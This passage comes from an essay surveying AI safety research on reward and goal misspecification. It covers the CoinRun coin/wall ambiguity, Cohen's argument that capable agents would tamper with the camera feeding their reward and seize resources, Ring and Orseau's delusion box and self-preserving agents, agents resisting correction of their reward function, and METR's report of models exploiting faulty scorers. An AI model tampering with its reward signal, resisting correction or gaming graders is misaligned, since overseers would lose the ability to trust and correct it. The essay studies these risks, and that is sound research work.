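A good pair of translations lets each model stand in for the other. To test this, the agent starts from a new state, translates it into the old model, predicts the result of an action there and translates the result back. This should agree with what the new model predicts directly. If $T^x$ holds a model's predictions for action $x$, $A$ holds what the agent would see in each state, and subscripts 0 and 1 mean old and new, the method looks for the translations that minimize

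$$\sum_x\Big[D(T_1^x\,\|\,\phi^{-1}T_0^x\phi)+D(T_0^x\,\|\,\phi T_1^x\phi^{-1})\Big]+D(A_1\,\|\,A_0\phi)+D(A_0\,\|\,A_1\phi^{-1})$$

Here $D$ adds up the Kullback–Leibler divergences between the two sets of predictions, and is 0 when they agree completely.

His example is a corridor. The agent can step left or right and can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. It thinks the corridor has four cells, and its goal is to stand in the last one. Then it learns that there are five. A search program found this translation:

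| | New cell 1 | New cell 2 | New cell 3 | New cell 4 | New cell 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old cell 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.503 | 0 | 0 |
| Old cell 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.496 | 1 | 0 |
| Old cell 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Each row also gives the new utilities if the agent's goal was to stand in that old cell. The bottom row gives 1 to the new right-hand end and 0 to the rest, so the agent goes there, as most people would expect.

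The middle cell is harder because it has no counterpart. Each corridor is the same as its mirror image, so new cell 3 is no more like old cell 2 than old cell 3, and the small difference between 0.503 and 0.496 is meaningless. De Blanc's program started from random translations and improved them step by step. Different runs stopped at different results, and he kept the best of ten.

Translated predictions are also poor around this cell. Stepping right from new cell 3 always takes the agent to new cell 4, but translating the prediction through the old model and back gives that result a probability of only about 36%.

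Even a perfect search would leave another problem. Suppose the designer had wanted the agent in old cell 2, which is one step from the left end and two steps from the right. In the longer corridor, the first description fits cell 2 and the second fits cell 3. The translation gives cell 2 a utility of 1 and cell 3 about half that. If the designer chose the old cell because it was two steps from a door at the right-hand end, the agent will now stand in the wrong place. The old model and utilities don't contain the designer's reason, so no translation based on them alone could recover it.

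De Blanc calls his method ad hoc and says it would take too much computation for large models. He offers it as a starting point and suggests studying how people reinterpret their own values when their view of the world changes.

### Concepts that different minds share

Translation would be easier if different minds tended to form the same concepts. Wentworth thinks they often do. Trees share a pattern, so examining one helps predict others, and even an alien with a very different model could find the concept of a tree useful. Researchers call such concepts *natural abstractions*.

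*Natural Latents* (2025) gives conditions under which one agent can be sure that its latent variable is a function of another agent's latent variables. Both agents must make the same predictions about what they can observe. The first agent's variable must account for everything that different parts of the data have in common, and each part must be enough to identify that variable.

For example, suppose a sack holds one of two varieties of wheat. In one variety, nine grains in ten are red, and in the other, one in ten. A farmer can identify the variety from the colours in a single large handful. Once she knows it, she can learn nothing more about the first handful from a second. Any other agent whose latent variables explain why the two handfuls resemble each other must encode the variety in those variables, even if it has no word for it. The result holds approximately when the conditions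 are nearly met.

The paper suggests that minds often agree on concepts in practice, since language works and neural networks seem to contain many concepts people can recognise. The neural networks are weaker evidence if they learned from human writing, because they could have picked up human concepts from the text even if no other kind of mind would need them.

The conditions fit trees and wheat better than some other things people value. The sincerity of a stranger's smile may have little effect on anything an observer could check, so the second condition can fail. Agents also don't always make the same predictions. De Blanc's two corridors differ in the number of steps from one end to the other, so the guarantee doesn't cover them as they stand.

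Sharing concepts with its designer also doesn't tell an agent which concept a reward was meant to pick out. Both might have good concepts of "coin" and "right-hand end", and the reward in CoinRun would fit either concept.

### Keeping two possible goals

An agent could keep several interpretations of the reward and wait for evidence that separates them. Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) tested this in *CoinRun* with an agent they call ACE. ACE first learned in ordinary levels, with the coin at the end. It then explored 50 levels with the coin elsewhere and received no reward in them. By comparing the new images with the old ones, it produced two hypotheses about the reward, which corresponded to reaching the end and getting the coin.

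One version pursued the average of the two. For the other, the agent could show a person a typical image of success under each hypothesis and ask which was right. The person's answer was a single bit of information, and the agent then trained on the hypothesis she chose. The researchers tested the agents on 50,000 levels:

| Agent | Levels in which it got the coin |
|---|---|
| Moves right at all times | 55.50% |
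| Ordinary training | 59.13% |
| ACE, averaging both hypotheses | 65.42% |
| ACE, after one answer from a person | 71.70% |

The ordinary agent did only slightly better than one that moved right without looking. In one level, the ordinary agent jumped up and down against the end wall with the coin behind it, while the ACE agent went back for the coin. But even the best agent missed the coin in more than a quarter of the levels. The result is hard for others to check because the method is proprietary, and Armstrong and colleagues work with the company that owns the algorithm.

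Averaging works in CoinRun because an agent can get the coin and then go to the end. It works less well when the hypotheses conflict. If the flight assistant averaged its weights with Alice's, it would get 0 for cost, −5 for stops and −0.5 for night flights. It would then choose correctly between the two new flights in the table, but it would be indifferent between two daytime flights that differed only in price, at 400 and 900 euros. Asking Alice one question about price would be much more useful than averaging.

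A question helps only if the right answer is among the hypotheses and the person can tell them apart. In CoinRun, the two images were easy to tell apart because one showed the character at a coin and the other showed it at a wall. Wentworth's two worlds could produce the same pictures. If they did, the person couldn't tell the agent which hypothesis was right.

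## A box that displays a score: when the signal becomes the target

In CoinRun, the reward was consistent with two goals, reaching the coin and reaching the end wall. A reward can also be consistent with the goal of controlling the equipment that delivers it. In 2022, Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne argued that a very capable agent would end up interfering with that equipment.

In an example from Cohen and coauthors, a magic box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always accurately measures how good the world is, which rules out the problem of measuring the wrong thing. A camera points at the box, a program reads the number from the picture, and the agent receives that number as its reward. The agent could model its reward as the number on the box, which they call the *distal* model, or as the number the camera sees, the *proximal* model. Both models fit every reward the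 agent has received so far, because nothing has come between the box and the camera.

Cohen and Hutter's *The danger of advanced artificial intelligence controlling its own feedback*, in The Conversation, describes how the agent could find out which model is right. Suppose the box shows 0.6, and the agent puts a sheet of paper showing 1 between the box and the camera. The agent receives a reward of 1, which rules out the distal model. From then on it acts to keep the camera's reading high, and the state of the world matters to the agent only where it affects that reading.

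The agent is right that its reward depends on the reading. In CoinRun, training on levels with the coin away from the wall helped because the reward still followed the coin. Here, when the box and the reading differ, the reward follows the reading, so training on such cases would teach the agent to pursue the reading rather than the box.

In the Hear This Idea interview *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, a host suggests covering the camera during training and telling the agent that those rewards don't count. Cohen answers that the agent would need another signal to mark them, such as a button press. The hypothesis "the reading counts unless someone presses the button" would then fit all the data. It is a little more complicated than the version without the button, and Cohen would like to know whether designers could make it so complicated that the agent never considered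 it.

### Six assumptions

Cohen and his co-authors conclude that such an agent would try to secure the camera permanently, against asteroids as well as people who might interfere. More energy could always make the camera slightly safer, so the agent would compete with people for all the energy there is. In the interview, Cohen lists six assumptions behind this conclusion and discusses where some of them fail:

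| Assumption | Where it might fail |
|---|---|
| The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person | A narrow task that doesn't require such hypotheses |
| It plans rationally and knows when information is worth getting | An agent that Cohen designed to break this assumption |
| It doesn't start out almost certain of the distal model | A chess program |
| Experiments cost it little | An agent that cares only about its next few rewards |
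| Some course of action would give it lasting control of its reward | An agent sealed in a room with its operator until its rewards end |
| It would beat less capable opponents, including people, if winning is possible | No exception given |

The third assumption looks the weakest, because it depends on how the agent happens to represent the world. We can test it by asking when the experiment with the paper would be worthwhile. Suppose the box shows 0.6 and the agent could hold the reading at 1 if the proximal model were right, a gain of 0.4 per step. If $q$ is the probability it gives that model, $T$ is the number of steps it cares about and $c$ is the cost of the experiment, it should experiment when

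$$0.4\,q\,T>c$$

If the cost is 1, an agent that cares about five steps should experiment only if $q$ is above 50%, while an agent that cares about a million steps should experiment if $q$ is above just 0.00025%.

One common way to assign starting probabilities halves a hypothesis's probability for every extra bit needed to describe it. A chess program's distal model needs only the rules of chess, while its proximal model also needs a planet, a computer and some way for pawn moves to affect them. If that took 100 extra bits, the program would have to plan ahead roughly $3\times10^{30}$ steps for the experiment to be worthwhile. An agent that works in an office already has to understand cameras and computers, so its proximal model might need only 20 extra bits, in which case 2.6 million steps would be enough. The assumption is therefore doubtful for a program that plays one game and fairly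 plausible for a general agent that plans far ahead.

This calculation leaves out the risk that people notice the experiment and switch the agent off, which could lose it a lot of reward. Cohen thinks an agent too weak to prevent this would avoid doing anything that looked bad. He is also fairly comfortable with an agent that counts only the next hour's rewards, since an hour is little time to gain control of anything important. But its designers would have to check that it couldn't stop the clock that ends the hour.

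The hosts also ask whether other AI systems could guard against such an agent. Cohen doubts it. If the guards would also take control of their own rewards given the chance, the agent could offer to secure their rewards along with its own, and they would have no reason to refuse. This reply depends on the guards also satisfying the first four assumptions. One host points out that large groups of people have tried to take over the world and failed, and Cohen agrees that it is hard.

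### Four agents and a delusion box

An agent is *wireheading* when it manipulates its reward signal at the expense of what the signal was meant to track. A familiar comparison is with the rats in a 1954 study by James Olds and Peter Milner, which reported that electrically stimulating certain parts of a rat's brain reinforced whatever the rat had been doing.

Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, asked whether agents with other aims would do something similar. They imagined a *delusion box* between the world and the agent's senses, which the agent can program. If the world produces the observation $o^e_t$ at step $t$ and the agent has chosen the program $d_t$, the agent sees

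$$o_t=d_t(o^e_t)$$

At first the box passes everything through unchanged. Ring and Orseau considered four ideal agents, with more computing power than any real computer could have, that differ in what they seek:

| The agent seeks | Does it keep using the box? | What the box shows it |
|---|---|---|
| Reward | Yes | A constant reward of 1, with its other inputs unchanged |
| A goal, judged by its observations | Yes | The shortest series of observations that counts as success |
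| Correct predictions | Yes | Something easy to predict |
| Knowledge | No | The world |

The reward-seeker has to be sufficiently confident that it has a delusion box. Let $P$ be the probability it gives to this, and $\bar r$ the average reward it expects if it has the box but leaves it alone. Using the box is worth at least $P$ per step. Leaving it alone is worth at most $P\bar r+(1-P)$, even if a world without a delusion box would always give the full reward of 1. The agent should therefore use the box once

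$$P>\frac{1}{2-\bar r}$$

If honest work scores 0.5 on average, the threshold is 67%. If it scores 0.9, the threshold is 91%, so an agent that already scores well honestly needs more evidence before it switches.

The goal-seeker can favor the delusion box at a much lower chance of having one. Ring and Orseau halve the goal's value with each step the agent takes. Suppose reaching the goal in the world takes ten steps, but three false observations would count as success. The agent then does better with the delusion box if the chance that it has one is above $2^{3-10}$, or about 0.8%. Replacing reward with a goal therefore doesn't help if the agent judges the goal by what it observes.

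The prediction-seeker can use the delusion box to make a dark room anywhere, by replacing its observations of a complicated world with a simple pattern. The knowledge-seeker tries to rule out as many possible worlds as it can. It learns nothing new about the world behind the box from the output of its own program, so it observes that world directly.

Ring and Orseau then suppose that the world can change the agents' code. A reward-seeker with a delusion box already has the maximum reward and only needs to keep receiving it. In a simplified case, its best behaviour is exactly that of an agent whose only aim is to keep its code intact. This resembles Cohen's agent guarding its camera. The prediction-seeker has a harder choice, because it must look at the world to avoid danger, but looking leads to prediction errors. The knowledge-seeker also protects its code, but survival alone does not achieve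 its goal.

Ring and Orseau conclude that a knowledge-seeker may be the best basis for a general AI. It behaves as designed, but the design gives it no reason to help anyone. An agent that sought only knowledge might let the farmer's wheat rot to find out which moulds would grow on it. Ring and Orseau also present most of their results as arguments about idealised agents rather than as formal proofs.

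### Judging tomorrow by today's standard

A designer could try to stop an agent from valuing a false signal by changing how it compares plans. In 2011 Daniel Dewey proposed agents that judge possible futures with a utility function instead of by the rewards they would receive. Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, in *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, describe a related principle, *current-RF optimization*, where RF stands for reward function. The agent predicts what will happen under each plan, then scores the result with the reward function it has now. If $s_t$ is the predicted state at step $t$ and $R_t$ is the function that would be in place by then, the two ways of scoring a plan are

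$$\text{by future functions: }\sum_t R_t(s_t)\qquad\qquad\text{by the present function: }\sum_t R_{\text{now}}(s_t)$$

Suppose a farm robot receives a reward of 1 for each load of dry grain it stores. It can spend tomorrow storing five loads, or it can rewrite its reward function to give 100 for an empty silo. Rewriting earns 100 and storing grain earns 5 if the robot scores each option with the function it would have tomorrow. But if it scores both with the function it has today, it stores the grain, because rewriting earns nothing.

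This protects the function but not necessarily its inputs. If the present function scores camera readings, a future with paper over the camera still gets the top score. The function has to score the state of the world as the agent's model describes it. The box agent would then predict that covering the camera leaves the world's score at 0.6, so it would gain nothing.

*Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* calls functions of this kind the natural way to avoid wireheading. They work only if the agent's model is accurate, but the article points out that a bad model also causes simpler disasters. For example, someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot herself.

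Writing the function is a harder problem. The magic box in the example displayed how good the world was, but no real designer has such a box. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) say that human preferences are too complex to write down, so AI systems work with objectives that are partly wrong. They describe most earlier examples of systems exploiting such objectives as benign, and say that developers can typically fix them by changing the objective. But they argue that when an agent is capable enough, pursuing any fixed objective about outcomes tends to end in catastrophe.

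The difficulty arises partly because people's beliefs get into the goals they specify. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* says that reward functions often combine what people want for its own sake with what they think will lead to it. A farmer might reward a robot for cutting early because she believes this keeps the grain dry. A robot that judged everything by that reward function would keep cutting early even after she bought a better dryer. It might also resist having the function corrected, since a robot with the corrected function would do worse by the current one.

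The agent could instead start out uncertain about the reward function and learn it while pursuing it. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues study such agents in *Pitfalls of Learning a Reward Function Online*. An agent of this kind may have a reason to influence what it learns. For example, if it could choose which of two people to ask about the goal, it might choose the one who was easier to please.

### A robot that picks up rubbish

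Alex Turner, another AI safety researcher, questions whether training an agent with reward would make it aim at reward. He describes reward as changing an agent by strengthening the processing that led to it. Suppose a person rewards a robot by pressing a button whenever it puts rubbish in a bin. The processing that led to the reward was about rubbish and bins, so that processing becomes stronger.

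Later the robot learns that the button produces the reward, and considers pressing it. On Turner's account, it judges this plan by its existing aims. If it pressed the button, training would turn it into a robot that presses buttons, and less rubbish would reach the bin. A robot that cares about tidying therefore has a reason not to press the button.

A host of Hear This Idea compares this with breeding dogs. If someone repeatedly picks the best of ten dogs at a task and breeds from it, later dogs will do better without needing to know that anyone is choosing. Turner gives the real example of evolution, which selected people for leaving descendants, though most people don't make that their main aim. He adds that selecting for reward selects equally for anything that always comes with it, as when training in CoinRun selected for reaching the wall.

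Cohen replies that a capable agent often has to find out what it is supposed to do. An agent that plays a series of unfamiliar video games must treat something it observes, such as the score, as evidence of success. That observation reaches the agent through a physical process that the agent might be able to change. He also finds it hard to believe that an agent could collect far more reward than any person without trying to.

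Cohen thinks evolution is slow and can learn only from what has happened. Sperm banks, for example, are too recent for it to have adapted people to them. A training program with a world model could test an agent in imagined new situations and correct it before they arose. He expects such programs to be much faster than evolution at getting rid of agents that miss chances for reward.

Turner limited his argument to agents that learn a policy directly, without planning through a model. Its implications are less clear for MuZero, which predicts its reward and searches for actions that lead to more. In 2025 he also acknowledged that language models have already been trained on text about rewards before reinforcement learning begins, so reinforcement learning may strengthen thoughts about reward after all. He regards this as a question for experiments.

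The two accounts agree more than they seem to about an agent that is still learning. If the robot happens to press the button early in training, the reward will strengthen button-pressing, whatever the robot was aiming at. Turner therefore suggests keeping the button out of reach until the robot can foresee how pressing it would change the robot itself. Cohen's conclusion is more likely to hold for an agent that keeps revising its idea of success after that point, because every new test would favour the signal.

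Some trained systems do act on information about how they are graded. In June 2025 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, reported that several recent models had sometimes gotten high scores by exploiting faults in the scoring instead of doing the task.

Such behaviour shows that a grader can become highly relevant to what a system does. But a system that aims only to pass a test also has a reason to exploit a faulty scorer, so the behaviour doesn't show that the system values reward for its own sake. It also doesn't fit Cohen's picture of a patient agent very well, since he expects such an agent to avoid behaviour that looks bad while people can still switch it off.

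### What a dose of heroin shows

Wentworth and his colleague David Lorell offer another account of reward, in which a person's values are latent variables in her model of the world and reward is evidence about them. She can't directly observe how much she values music or friendship, but she can infer it partly from how rewarding she finds them.

Their example is heroin, which produces an enormous reward. Someone who knows how the drug works can attribute the reward to its effect on her brain, and needn't conclude that heroin is one of the things she values. Suppose she starts out thinking there is a 5% chance that she would value some new experience. She expects a strong reward 90% of the time if she values it and 1% of the time if she doesn't. After a strong reward, the probability that she values it is

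$$\frac{0.05\times0.9}{0.05\times0.9+0.95\times0.01}\approx0.83$$

If she knows that the experience comes from a drug that gives a strong reward 90% of the time either way, the probability stays at 5%. The reward is equally large in both cases, but in the second it is not evidence about her values.

De Font-Reaulx defends a similar view and compares reward to the light that reaches the eye. The light changes a person's estimate of how far away a tree is, but the estimate is about the tree's distance, not the light. Likewise, reward changes an estimate of what he calls *basic value*, the hidden quantity the agent is trying to increase. Producing a false reward would then be like creating an optical illusion to make the tree look closer, and an agent that knew the source of the illusion would discount it.

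This would explain how a simple, innate signal could guide people towards complicated aims even though they don't aim at the signal itself. It would also explain how reasoning can change what someone wants before they receive any new reward. De Font-Reaulx gives the example of someone who wants a doughnut, reads that it contains 600 calories, and wants it less.

Basic value needn't correspond to anything in the world. De Font-Reaulx imagines Kurt, who tries to be as holy as possible. Kurt's estimates of holiness can explain what he does even if there is no such property. This explanation doesn't commit us to objective values, but it leaves Kurt in the same position as the person who wants ghosts to be happy.

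Byrnes raised a different difficulty in a discussion with Wentworth. If one latent variable in the world model counts as a person's values, something must connect that variable, and no other, to her decisions. The model might not contain a suitable variable. Byrnes prefers to place the value function outside the world model, in another part of the brain, where it assigns the valence that drives decisions. A person's world model can describe her value function, as it describes her arm, but both exist outside the model.

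Wentworth didn't have a full answer. His best guess was that the part of the model that represents values has a good deal of built-in structure. The discussion also led him to doubt that either people's values or their estimates of them control decisions directly, because people sometimes do things that they can see at the time go against their values. On this view, a person can correctly judge that heroin's reward is poor evidence about what she values and still take heroin.

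De Font-Reaulx shows that temporal-difference learning can find the right values if the reward signal is correct on average. It can fail if the signal is consistently wrong in one direction. If basic value depends on healthy eating but the signal responds to sugar, an agent that learns only from the signal will keep overvaluing sugar. To correct this, the agent needs other evidence about health and a model that treats sweetness as an imperfect sign of it.

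The agent with the camera would need a similar model. If it assumed from the start that the reading was evidence about the world, it would ignore a 1 that it knew came from a sheet of paper, and might remove the paper to see the box again. But it can't learn this assumption from its past rewards, because they are equally consistent with only the reading mattering.
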